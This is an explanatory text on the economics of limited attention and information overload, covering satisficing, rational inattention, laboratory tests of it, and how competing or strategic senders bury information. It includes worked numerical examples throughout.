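| T | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

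In the second state, the payoffs for M and R are swapped. If neither player knows the state, Dan's best choice is L, because M and R each give him nothing half the time. Carol expects this and chooses B, and they each get 2.

Now suppose that Dan learns the state and Carol knows that he has. Dan's best choice is R in the first state and M in the second, whatever Carol does. Carol therefore chooses T, and Dan gets 1.5 instead of 2. He would have got 3 if he had learned the state in secret. Promising to ignore what he knows would not help him, because if Carol believed him and chose B, he would do better to break his word.

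Senders can also exploit the effort that sorting takes. A company that must send its customers a notice it would rather they didn't read can add 19 worthless ones. A customer like the reader in the earlier example should then open none of the twenty, and is no better off than if the company had sent nothing. The economist Petra Persson has modelled sellers who bury information in this way.

But senders don't always hide more when attention takes effort. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024), a sender chooses how much to reveal to someone whose action it wants to influence. As long as attention takes little effort, the sender reveals more as that effort increases, because the receiver will attend only to information that is worth it.

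### Can ignoring information improve predictions?

In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that people can predict better by ignoring information, even when it is free. They present these *less-is-more effects*, which appear to contradict Good, as a challenge to the idea that a rational person uses all the evidence.

Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person first checks the most reliable cue, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, the person chooses that city and stops. Otherwise they move on to the next cue. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule on 20 real data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago schools had more dropouts. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical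 method that estimates how much weight to give each cue.

Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while regression looked up 7.7. Regression fitted the training data better, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately. Tallying, which uses all the cues but weights them equally, also predicted new cases more accurately than regression.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

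$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is the variation that no method can predict. A simple method may have more bias but less variance. For example, when Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to the temperature in London on 30 random days of the year 2000, more complicated curves always fitted those days better, but moderately simple ones predicted the other days best.

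Ignoring a cue can be more accurate than estimating its weight from a small sample. Suppose that the true weights of cues vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring a cue means setting its weight to zero, which gives an average squared error of $0.2^2$, or 0.04. Estimating the weight from $n$ observations, each with a noise variance of 1, gives an average squared error of $1/n$. With fewer than 25 observations, ignoring the cue is better on average than estimating its weight in this way.

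A Bayesian who knows that weights are usually small would instead shrink the estimate towards zero, by a greater proportion when there are fewer observations. With $n$ observations, the resulting error is $0.04/(1 + 0.04n)$.

| Observations | Error from ignoring the cue | Error from estimating its weight | Error of a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
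| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The Bayesian always does better than either regression or ignoring the cue, and always improves with more data. Less-is-more effects are therefore compatible with the theorem that free information cannot harm someone who makes the best use of it. Regression makes poor use of small samples because it doesn't account for which weights are likely. A Bayesian would ignore the cue if certain that its weight was zero.

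Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument for simple rules still applies in practice, because people often don't know how large weights tend to be and can't do the calculation. But simple rules don't always do better. In an artificial test with uncorrelated cues, take-the-best did worse than a more elaborate version that accounted for dependence between cues. With other cues it did better, and variance explained most of the difference in both cases.

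### When the full model is too large

Good's theorem assumes that a person can keep track of all the relevant probabilities. Pothos, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information overload for (bounded) rational agents*, ask what happens when there are too many to track. They define information overload as having more related questions than one can reason about consistently, rather than receiving inputs too fast.

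Pothos and colleagues describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who are trying to decide whether Brexit is a good idea. Both are honest, want to agree and reason as well as they can. Suppose the answer depends on nine other yes-or-no questions, such as whether Brexit will help the economy. With the main question, that makes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations of answers, and a full Bayesian needs a probability for each one. Pothos and colleagues estimate that storing $D$ probabilities takes $D \log_2 D$ bits, or 10,240 bits here. With twenty questions in total, it would take about 21 million bits.

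Alice and Bob could use fewer bits with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which questions directly affect which others. If each of ten questions depends on only three others, Alice needs about 80 probabilities instead of 1,024, and about 600 bits in all.

Full Bayesians have strong reasons to end up agreeing. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities must agree if each knows the other's current probabilities, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that people who start with different probabilities converge as they share more data, unless one of them ruled out the truth from the beginning. Neither guarantee holds if Alice and Bob have simplified the problem differently.

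For example, suppose Alice and Bob both start with even odds that Brexit will make imported cheese more expensive, and that a report predicting this is four times as likely if the prediction is true than if it is false. Alice's network treats each new report as independent, so after five reports her odds are over 1,000 to 1. Bob's treats later reports as copies of the first, so his odds stay at 4 to 1. They have seen the same evidence, and each has reasoned correctly from their own assumptions. A full Bayesian would give both assumptions some probability and use the evidence to judge between them, but that requires the larger model that Alice and Bob could not hold. They could also compare assumptions, though Pothos and colleagues think people find their assumptions hard to put into words.

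Alice and Bob could instead divide the questions into separate themes, or *knowledge partitions*, and reason consistently within each theme but not between them. Pothos and colleagues describe this with the mathematics of quantum mechanics, without claiming that the brain uses quantum physics. They represent an agent's beliefs as an arrow in a space of few dimensions, and each theme as a different set of axes for that space. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on the matching axis. Being certain about a question in one theme can therefore leave the agent uncertain about a question in another.

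If Alice thinks about the price of cheese as part of immigration and Bob thinks about it as part of finance, the same words can mean different things to them. They may disagree because they are answering different questions without noticing. Averaging their opinions may not help, since the wisdom of crowds depends on everyone judging the same thing.

For between 5 and 15 questions with two to four possible answers each, Pothos and colleagues calculate that both shortcuts are far less demanding than the full model. Partitions are slightly less demanding than networks, though this depends on how complicated the links between themes are. The researchers conclude that overload pushes even well-meaning people into simplifying, and that more information may deepen disagreement.

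The paper reports no experiment. Its calculations show that simplifying would save storage, but not that people simplify in these ways, or that two people's simplifications differ more when there are more questions. The model doesn't measure how far apart Alice and Bob end up, or whether either makes worse decisions than before. Researchers could test the model by giving pairs of people the same evidence about a few linked questions or many, asking each person which questions they think affect one another, and checking whether differences in those answers predict lasting disagreement.

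## How do economists model a decision maker with limited attention?

Most economic models of limited attention assume that people use their attention as well as they can. In rational inattention, the leading theory, a person chooses what to learn and how precisely, weighing the benefit of information against the effort of processing it. Almost half a century earlier, Herbert Simon had proposed instead that people facing a complicated choice look for an option that is good enough.

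### Satisficing

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people work out the payoff and probability of every outcome when a decision has any complexity, or that they could. He described a simpler procedure. A person sets an *aspiration level*, the least they would find satisfactory, examines the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Economists call this satisficing, a word that does not appear in the paper. (Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, trace the phrase "bounded rationality" to a book he published in 1957.)

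One of Simon's examples is a house seller who would accept $15,000 and has to answer each offer before the next one comes. The best rule, which he worked out in an appendix, is to accept any offer higher than the price the seller can expect by waiting. Suppose one offer comes each day for three days, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must sell on the third day. On the second day, waiting would bring $15,000 on average, so the seller should accept anything higher. On the first day, waiting would bring $16,250 on average, so the seller should accept only an offer above that. This plan earns $16,953 on average.

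A satisficer who accepts anything above $15,000 earns $16,875, only $78 less. One who holds out for $19,000 until the last day earns $15,855. Satisficing therefore works well only with a sensible aspiration level, and calculating the best level requires the knowledge of probabilities that Simon thought people lacked. He suggested that people adjust their level by experience, raising it when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering it when they are not.

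Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that a chess position in the middle of a game has about $10^{24}$ possible continuations over the next sixteen moves. A player who stops at the first move they find that leads to a clearly won position might examine fewer than a hundred of them.

A satisficer stops at the first satisfactory option, so the options after it make no difference to the choice. This fits the behavior of the shoppers who looked up only a small fraction of the facts available to them. But it means that the choice depends on the order in which a person examines the options, and Simon had no theory to predict that order.

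### Rational inattention

The macroeconomist Christopher Sims kept the assumption that people do the best they can, but limited how much information they can process. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), he assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel with finite capacity in Shannon's sense.

Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, wanted to explain why prices and spending react slowly, and somewhat randomly, to news that anyone can look up. Other economists had attributed this to the cost of changing a price or to delays in receiving information. Sims objected that such models fit the data only with elaborate assumptions that are hard to check. A model in which people have limited capacity to process information needs fewer of these assumptions, and it matches the everyday experience of coming across far more relevant information than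 one responds to.

The model has four steps, which an employer reading job applications can illustrate.

1. The employer starts with a prior, a probability $g(x)$ for each possible state of the world $x$. Here the state is how good the applicant is.
2. The employer chooses what kind of signal to get. It can be about anything and as precise or vague as the employer likes, from a glance at the last job title to a careful check of every claim.
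3. After seeing the signal, the employer revises the prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action $y$ with the highest expected utility, such as hiring or rejecting the applicant.
4. The employer pays for the signal in proportion to the mutual information between signal and state, which measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty on average.

Paying for two different signals that lead to the same action would be a waste, so the best plan has one signal for each action. The employer's problem is then to decide how likely each action should be in each state, so as to maximise

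$$E[U(y,x)] - \lambda\, I(y;x).$$

Here $U$ is the utility of the action in that state, $I$ is the mutual information and $\lambda$ is the utility given up to process one more unit of information. Economists usually measure this information in nats, and a $\lambda$ of 1 per nat equals about 0.69 per bit.

In the other main version, a person can process information without losing utility up to a hard limit $\kappa$, so that $I(y;x) \le \kappa$, and $\lambda$ is the utility that a little more capacity would add. When the stakes rise, a person who loses utility with each unit of information processed will process more, while a person who has reached a hard limit can only move attention from one thing to another.

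The price covers only the mental work of processing information that is already available. Sims contrasts this with the cost of finding something out, as when a drug company runs a trial. A trial of a drug with an even chance of working yields one bit, and so does stepping outside to check for rain when the chance of rain is also even, but the number of bits is not a useful guide to what either would cost.

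### The logit rule

In the simplest case there are two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If a person picks the better option with probability $q$, their expected utility is $q$ and the net value is

$$q - \lambda\left[\ln 2 + q \ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)\right],$$

where the square brackets contain the mutual information in nats. At the best $q$, a slight increase in accuracy adds as much utility as it costs, so $1 = \lambda \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, and therefore

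$$q = \frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda} + 1}.$$

| Price of information, $\lambda$ | Chance of choosing the better option | Information processed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.87 bits |

Doubling the payoff has the same effect on accuracy as halving $\lambda$. The person never becomes perfectly accurate, because the last small improvements always take more attention than they are worth.

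Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), extended this to any number of options and any prior. In state $x$, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{P(i)\, e^{U(i,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P(j)\, e^{U(j,x)/\lambda}},$$

where $P(i)$ is how often the person chooses $i$ on average across all states. (Engh (2026) has since proved the main results in another way and extended them to arbitrary sets of options.) Without the $P(i)$ terms, this is the logit formula that economists have long used to describe choices. They usually attributed the randomness to differences in taste, while in rational inattention it comes from mistakes that are not worth avoiding.

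The $P(i)$ terms account for what the person believed beforehand. Suppose an employer gains 1 from hiring a good applicant, loses 1 from hiring a bad one and gets 0 from rejecting anyone, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. After reading an application, the employer either believes the applicant has an 88% chance of being good and hires them, or believes the chance is 12% and rejects them. The prior affects how often each belief occurs but not the beliefs themselves. If 30% of applicants are good, the employer hires 24 of every 100, and 21 of those are good.

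| Share of good applicants in the group | Does the employer read applications? | Share of good applicants hired | Share of bad applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | Yes | 70% | 4% |
| 50% | Yes | 88% | 12% |
| 70% | Yes | 96% | 30% |
| 90% | No | 100% | 100% |

A good applicant from the group with 30% good applicants therefore has a much worse chance than an equally good one from the group with 70%. When the prior is below 12% or above 88%, reading is not worth the effort, so the employer follows the prior. The survey *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) calls this attention discrimination and notes that it adds to other kinds of bias.

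The rule also avoids a flaw in ordinary logit that Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose half of travellers take the train and half take a bus, and the bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. Ordinary logit predicts that each of the three will get a third of the travellers. A rationally inattentive traveller gains nothing by telling the buses apart, so the train keeps its half and each bus gets a quarter.

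### Dividing attention between variables

Rational inattention models also determine which information gets priority. Suppose a café owner forecasts tomorrow's demand for coffee and tea, which are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 for coffee and 1 for tea. The owner's loss is the sum of the squared forecast errors, so the expected loss without further information is $4 + 1 = 5$.

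Reducing the variance of a normal variable from $\sigma^2$ to $v$ takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/v)$ bits. Spending $b$ bits on a variable therefore leaves a variance of

$$v = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2b},$$

so each full bit cuts the variance to a quarter. A small extra amount of information reduces $v$ at a rate of $2 \ln 2 \times v$, or about $1.39v$ per bit. The owner should therefore always spend the next scrap of capacity on whichever drink has more variance left.

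The owner first devotes all capacity to coffee, until its variance has fallen from 4 to 1, which takes exactly one bit. After that the two have equal priority, so the owner splits any further capacity evenly. A second bit gives half a bit to each and halves both variances.

| Capacity (bits) | Bits on coffee | Bits on tea | Variance left, coffee | Variance left, tea | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
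| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Splitting a single bit evenly would leave variances of 2 and 0.5, for a loss of 2.5 instead of 2. If the owner faces no limit but each nat adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the owner does best to learn about each drink until its remaining variance is $\lambda/2$, and to ignore a drink whose variance is already at or below that. A $\lambda$ of 2 leads to the one-bit plan and a $\lambda$ of 1 to the two-bit plan. At 8 or more, the owner ignores both drinks.

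If mistakes about tea cost ten times as much, the owner compares 10 with 4 and starts with tea. This resembles ranking messages by their value per minute, except that a doctor working down a ranked inbox finishes each message before starting the next. The café owner turns to tea with coffee only half understood, because each further bit about coffee is worth less than the last.

On average, the owner's forecast for each drink moves by only a fraction $1 - v/\sigma^2$ of any change in demand for it. With one bit, this is 75% for coffee and zero for tea. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt used the same mechanism in 2009 to explain why companies change their prices often but respond slowly to monetary policy changes. Conditions in a company's own market vary much more than those in the whole economy, so managers mostly watch their own market.

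These results depend on the normal distributions and squared-error losses. Sims criticised colleagues who assumed normal uncertainty for convenience when their own models implied that people would choose a different form of uncertainty. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (Jung, Kim and colleagues) shows that the best plan often uses only a few distinct actions, even when any number is possible. A shop that could set any price may do best to alternate between a regular price and a sale price, because small adjustments would use up processing capacity and gain little.

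### Sparsity

Xavier Gabaix, an economist at Harvard, developed a model without random signals. In the version that Gabaix (2018), in *Behavioral Inattention*, sets out, a person perceives a variable $x$ as

$$x^s = m\,x + (1-m)\,x^d.$$

The default $x^d$ is the value that comes to mind without any thought, and $m$ is the person's level of attention, from 0 for none to 1 for full. For example, suppose a shopper sees a price of $100 and has to add $7 in tax at the till. If the default for the tax is zero, the shopper perceives a total of $107 when $m$ is 1 and $103.50 when $m$ is 0.5.

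Gabaix's model is sparse because most weights are zero. Someone choosing wine for dinner thinks about its price and quality, and ignores interest rates and their own future income, although these matter slightly in principle. In the simplest version, paying full attention to a variable costs $k$ and paying partial attention costs $km$. If the default is the average, a person with weight $m$ misjudges the variable by $(1-m)x$. With squared-error losses, they choose $m$ to minimise $(1-m)^2\sigma^2 + km$, which gives

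$$m = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For the café owner with $k = 2$, the weight is 75% for coffee and zero for tea. Rational inattention with $\lambda = 2$ gives the same average reactions, but the two models predict different mistakes. In Gabaix's model, the owner underreacts to coffee demand by a quarter every time, so the expected loss on coffee is 0.25. The rationally inattentive owner underreacts by the same amount on average but also makes random errors, which add 0.75 to the expected loss. Rational inattention better describes someone who judges the same situation differently on different days.

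Sparsity is easier to use when there are many variables, but the researcher has to choose the default. Gabaix collected studies that measured attention, $m$, for instance from how shoppers react to taxes not included in the shelf price, and found an average of 0.44. Attention was higher where more was at stake. The average is probably lower than it would be across all decisions, since researchers tend to study settings where they expect people to overlook something.

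### Testing the theory with coloured balls

Ordinary records of what people choose can't show how much attention they paid. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) gives the example of someone who takes an orange when an apple was also available. They may have preferred the orange or never noticed the apple. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs to know the true state and see how often people choose each action in each state.

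*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018), a draft of an article published in 2023, reports four laboratory experiments with students in New York. Participants saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoff depended on how many were red. They repeated each problem at least fifty times. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could be almost certain of the answer, but most people didn't count.

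In the first experiment, 28 participants knew that there were either 49 or 51 red balls. They could take a safe option worth 50 points, or a risky one that paid a little more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. Each point was a 1% chance of winning $20. With so little to gain, most people had no reason to look closely. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This gave participants a reason to find out how many there were, and those who concluded there were 51 had good reason to choose the risky option.

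When there were in fact 51 red balls, adding another option raised the share who chose the existing risky option from 28% to 56%. This could not have happened if people differed only in their tastes, or if they perceived the screen equally well whatever the stakes, so it is good evidence that people adjust how much they learn.

The second experiment varied the reward for a right answer. Its 52 participants chose between two actions, and each point gave them a 1% chance of winning $40. The logit rule lets us calculate $\lambda$ from the accuracy at each reward level, and $\lambda$ should be the same at every level.

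| Reward for a right answer (points) | Share of right answers | Price of information implied by the logit rule (points per nat) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 45 |
| 70 | 73% | 70 |
| 95 | 75% | 86 |

The implied price rose twelvefold. If the price had been constant at 7 points, people would have been right 99.7% of the time at a reward of 40. A model with a hard limit on processing capacity fits no better, because people at their limit could not have become more accurate as the reward rose.

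The averages could mislead, because people differed widely. Some were nearly always right even for 5 points, and others hardly did better than chance at any reward. But when Dean and Neligh compared pairs of rewards person by person, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the logit rule predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly faster in only 8. The stakes were also small, since they paid for only one question out of 200, and even at 95 points a right answer was worth about 19 cents on average.

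A looser version of the theory did much better. It assumes only that people use what they learn sensibly and act as if learning had some cost, whatever its form. In this experiment, it predicts little more than that accuracy should not fall when rewards rise, and 81% of participants showed no significant violation.

The third experiment had 54 participants and varied the prior probability of two states, 47 or 53 red balls. As in the hiring example, the prediction is that people keep arriving at the same two beliefs as one state becomes more likely, until the prior passes one of those beliefs and looking is no longer worthwhile. The same prediction follows from mutual information and every other *posterior-separable* cost, meaning one that depends on the average reduction in some measure of uncertainty. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) reports that most research on rational inattention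 has used costs of this kind.

The evidence was mixed. About 30% of the participants who should have stopped looking did so, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have carried on. Those who should have carried on reached roughly the same beliefs as before, with only one significant difference in six comparisons.

An experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) found a clearer violation. Participants could judge a grid themselves or rely on outside information. With posterior-separable costs, a person should either follow the outside information without looking or look until the evidence is strong enough to decide. Some participants instead studied the grid for a while and then changed their guess. Among those who changed their guesses, 53% had spent substantial time on the grid in the first five rounds and 36% in the last five. This makes sense if evidence builds up gradually,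 so that a person can start looking, find nothing convincing and fall back on what others say.

### Do people know what attention costs them?

Choosing the best signal seems to require more calculation than the decision it informs, which is odd for a person with limited capacity. Simon made a similar point in 1955 when he argued that people generally do not know how much effort it takes to find better options. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that the theory describes people as if they had already worked out the best signal, and that it suits decisions they make often. A manager who reads hundreds of applications has learned where to look, while a driver about to hit a car that has spun out of control has had no such practice.

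Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested whether people understand their own costs of attention. They gave participants tasks that required attention and asked what they would pay to make the tasks easier. Suppose the easier version raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. For someone who allocates attention perfectly, each extra dollar of reward for a right answer should add about 20 cents to the value of the easier version, whatever form the cost of attention takes.

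People offered more for easier tasks when the reward was higher, but in every experiment the increase was smaller than the model predicts. Practice and feedback did not reliably correct this. The shortfall is a more serious problem for the model than a poor fit to the logit rule, because replacing mutual information with another cost function would not fix it.

### When some states are harder to tell apart

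Mutual information does not depend on how similar two states are. By this measure, telling 50 red balls from 51 takes as much attention as telling 10 from 90, if the probabilities are the same. Luce had raised the same problem with tones. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) cites work showing that this omission can make the theory's predictions very different from how one would expect people to behave.

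Dean and Neligh's fourth experiment tested the logit rule with 23 participants. The number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 equally likely values, centred on an even split. One action paid $10 if the number was in the lower half of the range, and the other paid $10 if it was in the upper half. Because the payoff depended only on which half the number was in, the logit rule predicts that mistakes are as common with 51 red balls as with 60. Accuracy instead rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from an even split.

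Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that entropy fits such tasks poorly, but they defend it for information that is available in a convenient form. If a person could ask someone "which colour are there more of?", the answer would be equally easy to understand with 49 red balls or 10. Reading a well-organised application or a doctor's one-line summary may be closer to this than to inspecting balls on a screen. They expect different kinds of decision to need different cost functions.

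Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed a cost that allows for similarity. They group the states into overlapping *neighbourhoods* and charge for information within each one:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i \Pr(X_i)\,\lambda_i\, I_i.$$

Here $\Pr(X_i)$ is the probability that the true state lies in neighbourhood $X_i$, $\lambda_i$ is the price of information there, and $I_i$ is the mutual information between signal and state, given that the state is in that neighbourhood. For the balls, one neighbourhood contains every number and each of the others contains two adjacent numbers. Someone who always answers "blue" for 50 and "red" for 51 incurs a high information cost in the neighbourhood that contains those two. Letting the answers change gradually from one number to the next lowers the cost, so most mistakes occur near the middle.

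Dean and Neligh compared models using a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Adding neighbourhoods lowered the score from 479 to 313 on the fourth experiment but didn't improve it on the second, which had only two states. The problem in the second experiment was the slow response to rewards, and a cost that grew with roughly the fourth power of mutual information lowered the score from 372 to 41. Under that cost, doubling the information processed multiplies the cost by about nineteen. For the two experiments together, the best model combined neighbourhoods with a more flexible measure of uncertainty than entropy, and scored 624 against 1,681 for mutual information.

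In a 2023 article, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz assumed that two independent tests cost as much together as they do separately, and that a 50% chance of running a test costs half as much as running it. A cost proportional to mutual information violates the first assumption. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time and both results are equally likely. Running it once yields 0.53 bits, but running it twice yields only 0.74, because the second result is partly predictable from the first. The second test would therefore cost less than half as much as the first, although it takes the same work.

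Their assumptions lead to the cost

$$\sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij} \sum_s f_i(s) \ln \frac{f_i(s)}{f_j(s)},$$

where $f_i(s)$ is the probability of signal $s$ in state $i$. The inner sum measures how strongly the signal tends to favour state $i$ over state $j$ when $i$ is true, and the weight $\beta_{ij}$ expresses how hard the two are to tell apart. When the states are numbers, Pomatto and his colleagues let the weight fall with the square of the gap between them, so equally strong evidence costs a hundredth as much for 50 against 60 as for 50 against 51. Perfect certainty is infinitely expensive, whereas under mutual information it costs only one bit to be sure which of two equally likely states is true.

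This cost explains why people make more mistakes near the middle, but it does not fully explain the slow response to rewards. When set to match the 67% accuracy at 5 points in the second experiment, it predicts 98% at 95 points, but people reached 75%. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) shows that with a mutual information cost, the *attention elasticity*, which measures how strongly attention responds to incentives, is one for every prior and payoff. The paper proposes a family of costs that lets the elasticity vary.

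Nearly all of these cost functions imply that people learn more about what matters more to them, so for many purposes the choice among them makes little difference. It can make a large difference when people have to guess what others will do. Stephen Morris and Ming Yang found that such models can have one equilibrium or many, depending on how costly it is to tell nearby states apart.

### Neglect without harm

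The standard model explains why people neglect information, but not how extra inputs could harm them, because it assumes that ignoring an input uses no capacity. Suppose the café owner with one bit of capacity also starts receiving a hundred football scores a day, none of which affects demand. The owner still uses the whole bit on coffee and expects to lose 2. The formula counts only information used in the owner's decision, so the number of inputs does not appear in it.

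New *responsibilities* can hurt performance. Suppose the owner has two bits and starts selling cakes, whose demand also has a variance of 4. The best plan now leaves a variance of 1 for each product, so the loss on coffee and tea together rises from 1 to 2. The owner is still better off having information about cakes, because ignoring it would keep the loss on drinks at 1 but leave a loss of 4 on cakes, for a total of 5 instead of 3. An observer who looked only at the drinks might blame information overload.

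Extra inputs do harm if recognising them uses capacity, as with the alerts that doctors had to open. Suppose the owner can't avoid seeing football scores, and recognising each one as irrelevant uses a hundredth of a bit. Fifty scores a day use half of the owner's one bit of capacity and raise the expected loss from 2 to 3. A hundred use all of it, and the loss returns to 5, as if the owner knew nothing about demand.

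## What happens when many senders compete for the same attention?

When many senders want the same person's attention, low communication costs can leave that person worse off, even if everyone acts sensibly. Most unwanted information comes from someone who hopes to gain by sending it. Each sender weighs the cost of a message against its likely return and ignores the other messages it pushes aside. Some economists therefore treat the number of messages a person receives as the result of senders' choices, which depend on the cost of sending, rather than as given.

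### Attention to one sender at the expense of another

Petra Persson's 2018 work on sellers who bury information starts from a model of competition between senders. Several experts each want a decision maker to do something, and each earns a fixed amount if she does. Suppose a homeowner is considering solar panels from one company and a boiler from another. Each product gains her 20 if it suits her house and loses her 30 if it doesn't, and at first nobody, including the seller, knows whether it does. If the chance that a product suits her is $p$, buying it without finding out more is worthwhile when $20p > 30(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 60%.

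The buyer can also try to find out. Her chance of succeeding rises with her attention and with the seller's effort to explain, and each makes the other more effective. Her total attention is fixed, so giving more to the panels leaves less for the boiler.

If a buyer thinks the chance that a product suits her is below 60%, she won't buy it unless she learns that it does, so the seller works to get her attention. Above 60%, she will buy it unless she learns that it doesn't suit her, so the seller explains nothing and hopes she looks elsewhere.

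Below the threshold, finding out for certain is worth $20p$ to her, which is 8 at a 40% chance and 12 at 60%. Above it, finding out saves her from a bad purchase and is worth $30(1-p)$, which falls to 3 at 90%. Her attention to the boiler therefore rises as it looks more promising, drops at 60%, when its seller stops helping, and then keeps falling. If she doubts the panels, their seller loses her attention to the boiler when the boiler looks fairly promising, but regains it once the boiler looks like a safe purchase.

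### When it becomes cheaper to reach people

In Persson's model, a decision maker can hear only two experts and must choose them before hearing either. Each expert can pay to send her a cue, a short message with reliable evidence of how promising his offer is, which takes her effort to read. There are a limited number of good offers and an unlimited number of poor ones.

If sending a cue is very expensive, no expert sends one. As the price falls, experts with good offers enter first, because the receiver is more likely to accept their offers once she has heard them. She doesn't need to read the cues yet, because only experts with good offers send them. She gains from the first two good experts who enter, but not from any more. Once the price is low enough that experts with poor offers also send cues, she has to read the cues to avoid them.

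A simplified example, in which she hears only one expert, shows why she eventually gives up. Suppose hearing a good offer is worth 8 to her and hearing a poor one 3, and reading each cue lowers her payoff by 0.5. If a share $g$ of the offers are good, she reads $1/g$ cues on average to find one, for a net value of $8 - 0.5/g$. Picking an offer at random is worth $3 + 5g$.

| Share of good offers | Best plan | Cues read on average | Net value |
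|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Pick at random | 0 | 8 |
| 50% | Read until a good one turns up | 2 | 7 |
| 25% | Read until a good one turns up | 4 | 6 |
| 12.5% | Read until a good one turns up | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | Pick at random | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1% | Pick at random | 0 | 3.05 |

The recipient reads more as good offers become rarer, but stops reading altogether once they make up less than about 11% of the offers, even though all the good ones are still there. The problem resembles the earlier inbox with one useful message, except that the senders now determine how many useless ones arrive.

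Persson uses "information overload" only for this last pattern, in which a person receives more cues, reads fewer of them and ends up worse off. That is a narrower meaning than inputs exceeding capacity. She attributes this overload to senders not considering one another, because a single company that owned all the offers would send cues for only two good ones. When cues cost almost nothing, experts who could pay to improve their offers would not do so, because the person receiving the cues could no longer find the better offers.

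### Burying a bad feature

A seller without rivals may create the clutter himself, like the company that hid an unwelcome notice among 19 worthless ones. In Persson's model, the customer can study only a fixed number of details. Suppose she has time to study two clauses of a bank's terms, and the law requires the bank to disclose one that might change her mind. If the bank adds 39 harmless clauses that look the same, her chance of studying the important one is 5%. Persson proves that the seller sends more irrelevant information as the cost of sending it falls, until the customer decides as if the law did not exist.

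Also requiring clear information may not solve the problem, because in Persson's model the seller can respond by complicating the product. Suppose a tenant values a flat at 1,000 a month and expects to pay 900 in total, although the total could be as high as 1,100. If the landlord charges a single rent, she looks at it and refuses when it is over 1,000. If the landlord splits the charge into twenty fees, each at most 10 higher than she expects, the two she has time to check can exceed her expectations by at most 20 in total. She therefore signs even when all the fees add up to more than 1,000, although each one is clearly stated.

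Persson concludes that regulators may have to control the design of products as well as what sellers say about them. But a rule requiring landlords to state the total cost would also protect this tenant. Such a rule is harder to write for a bank account or a phone contract, where the total cost depends on how the customer uses it.

### Do sellers obscure their prices?

Bank documents largely fit the model's prediction. The Pew Health Group found that the checking account disclosures of the ten largest American banks had a median length of 111 pages. But this is weak evidence of a strategy, because cautious lawyers also produce long documents. A better test would be whether documents grow when a new rule forces a bank to reveal something unwelcome.

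Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison found clearer signs of strategy in a 2009 study of small online shops that sold computer memory through a price-comparison site. Buyers there were extremely sensitive to price. Shops advertised a low-quality product at a very low price, then tried to sell visitors a better one at a higher margin.

Clear totals can help people, at least when the seller has not had time to adapt. In an experiment Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse published in 2011, some payday loan customers saw how much a loan's fees would add up to over several months. They borrowed less afterwards than customers who had not seen the total.

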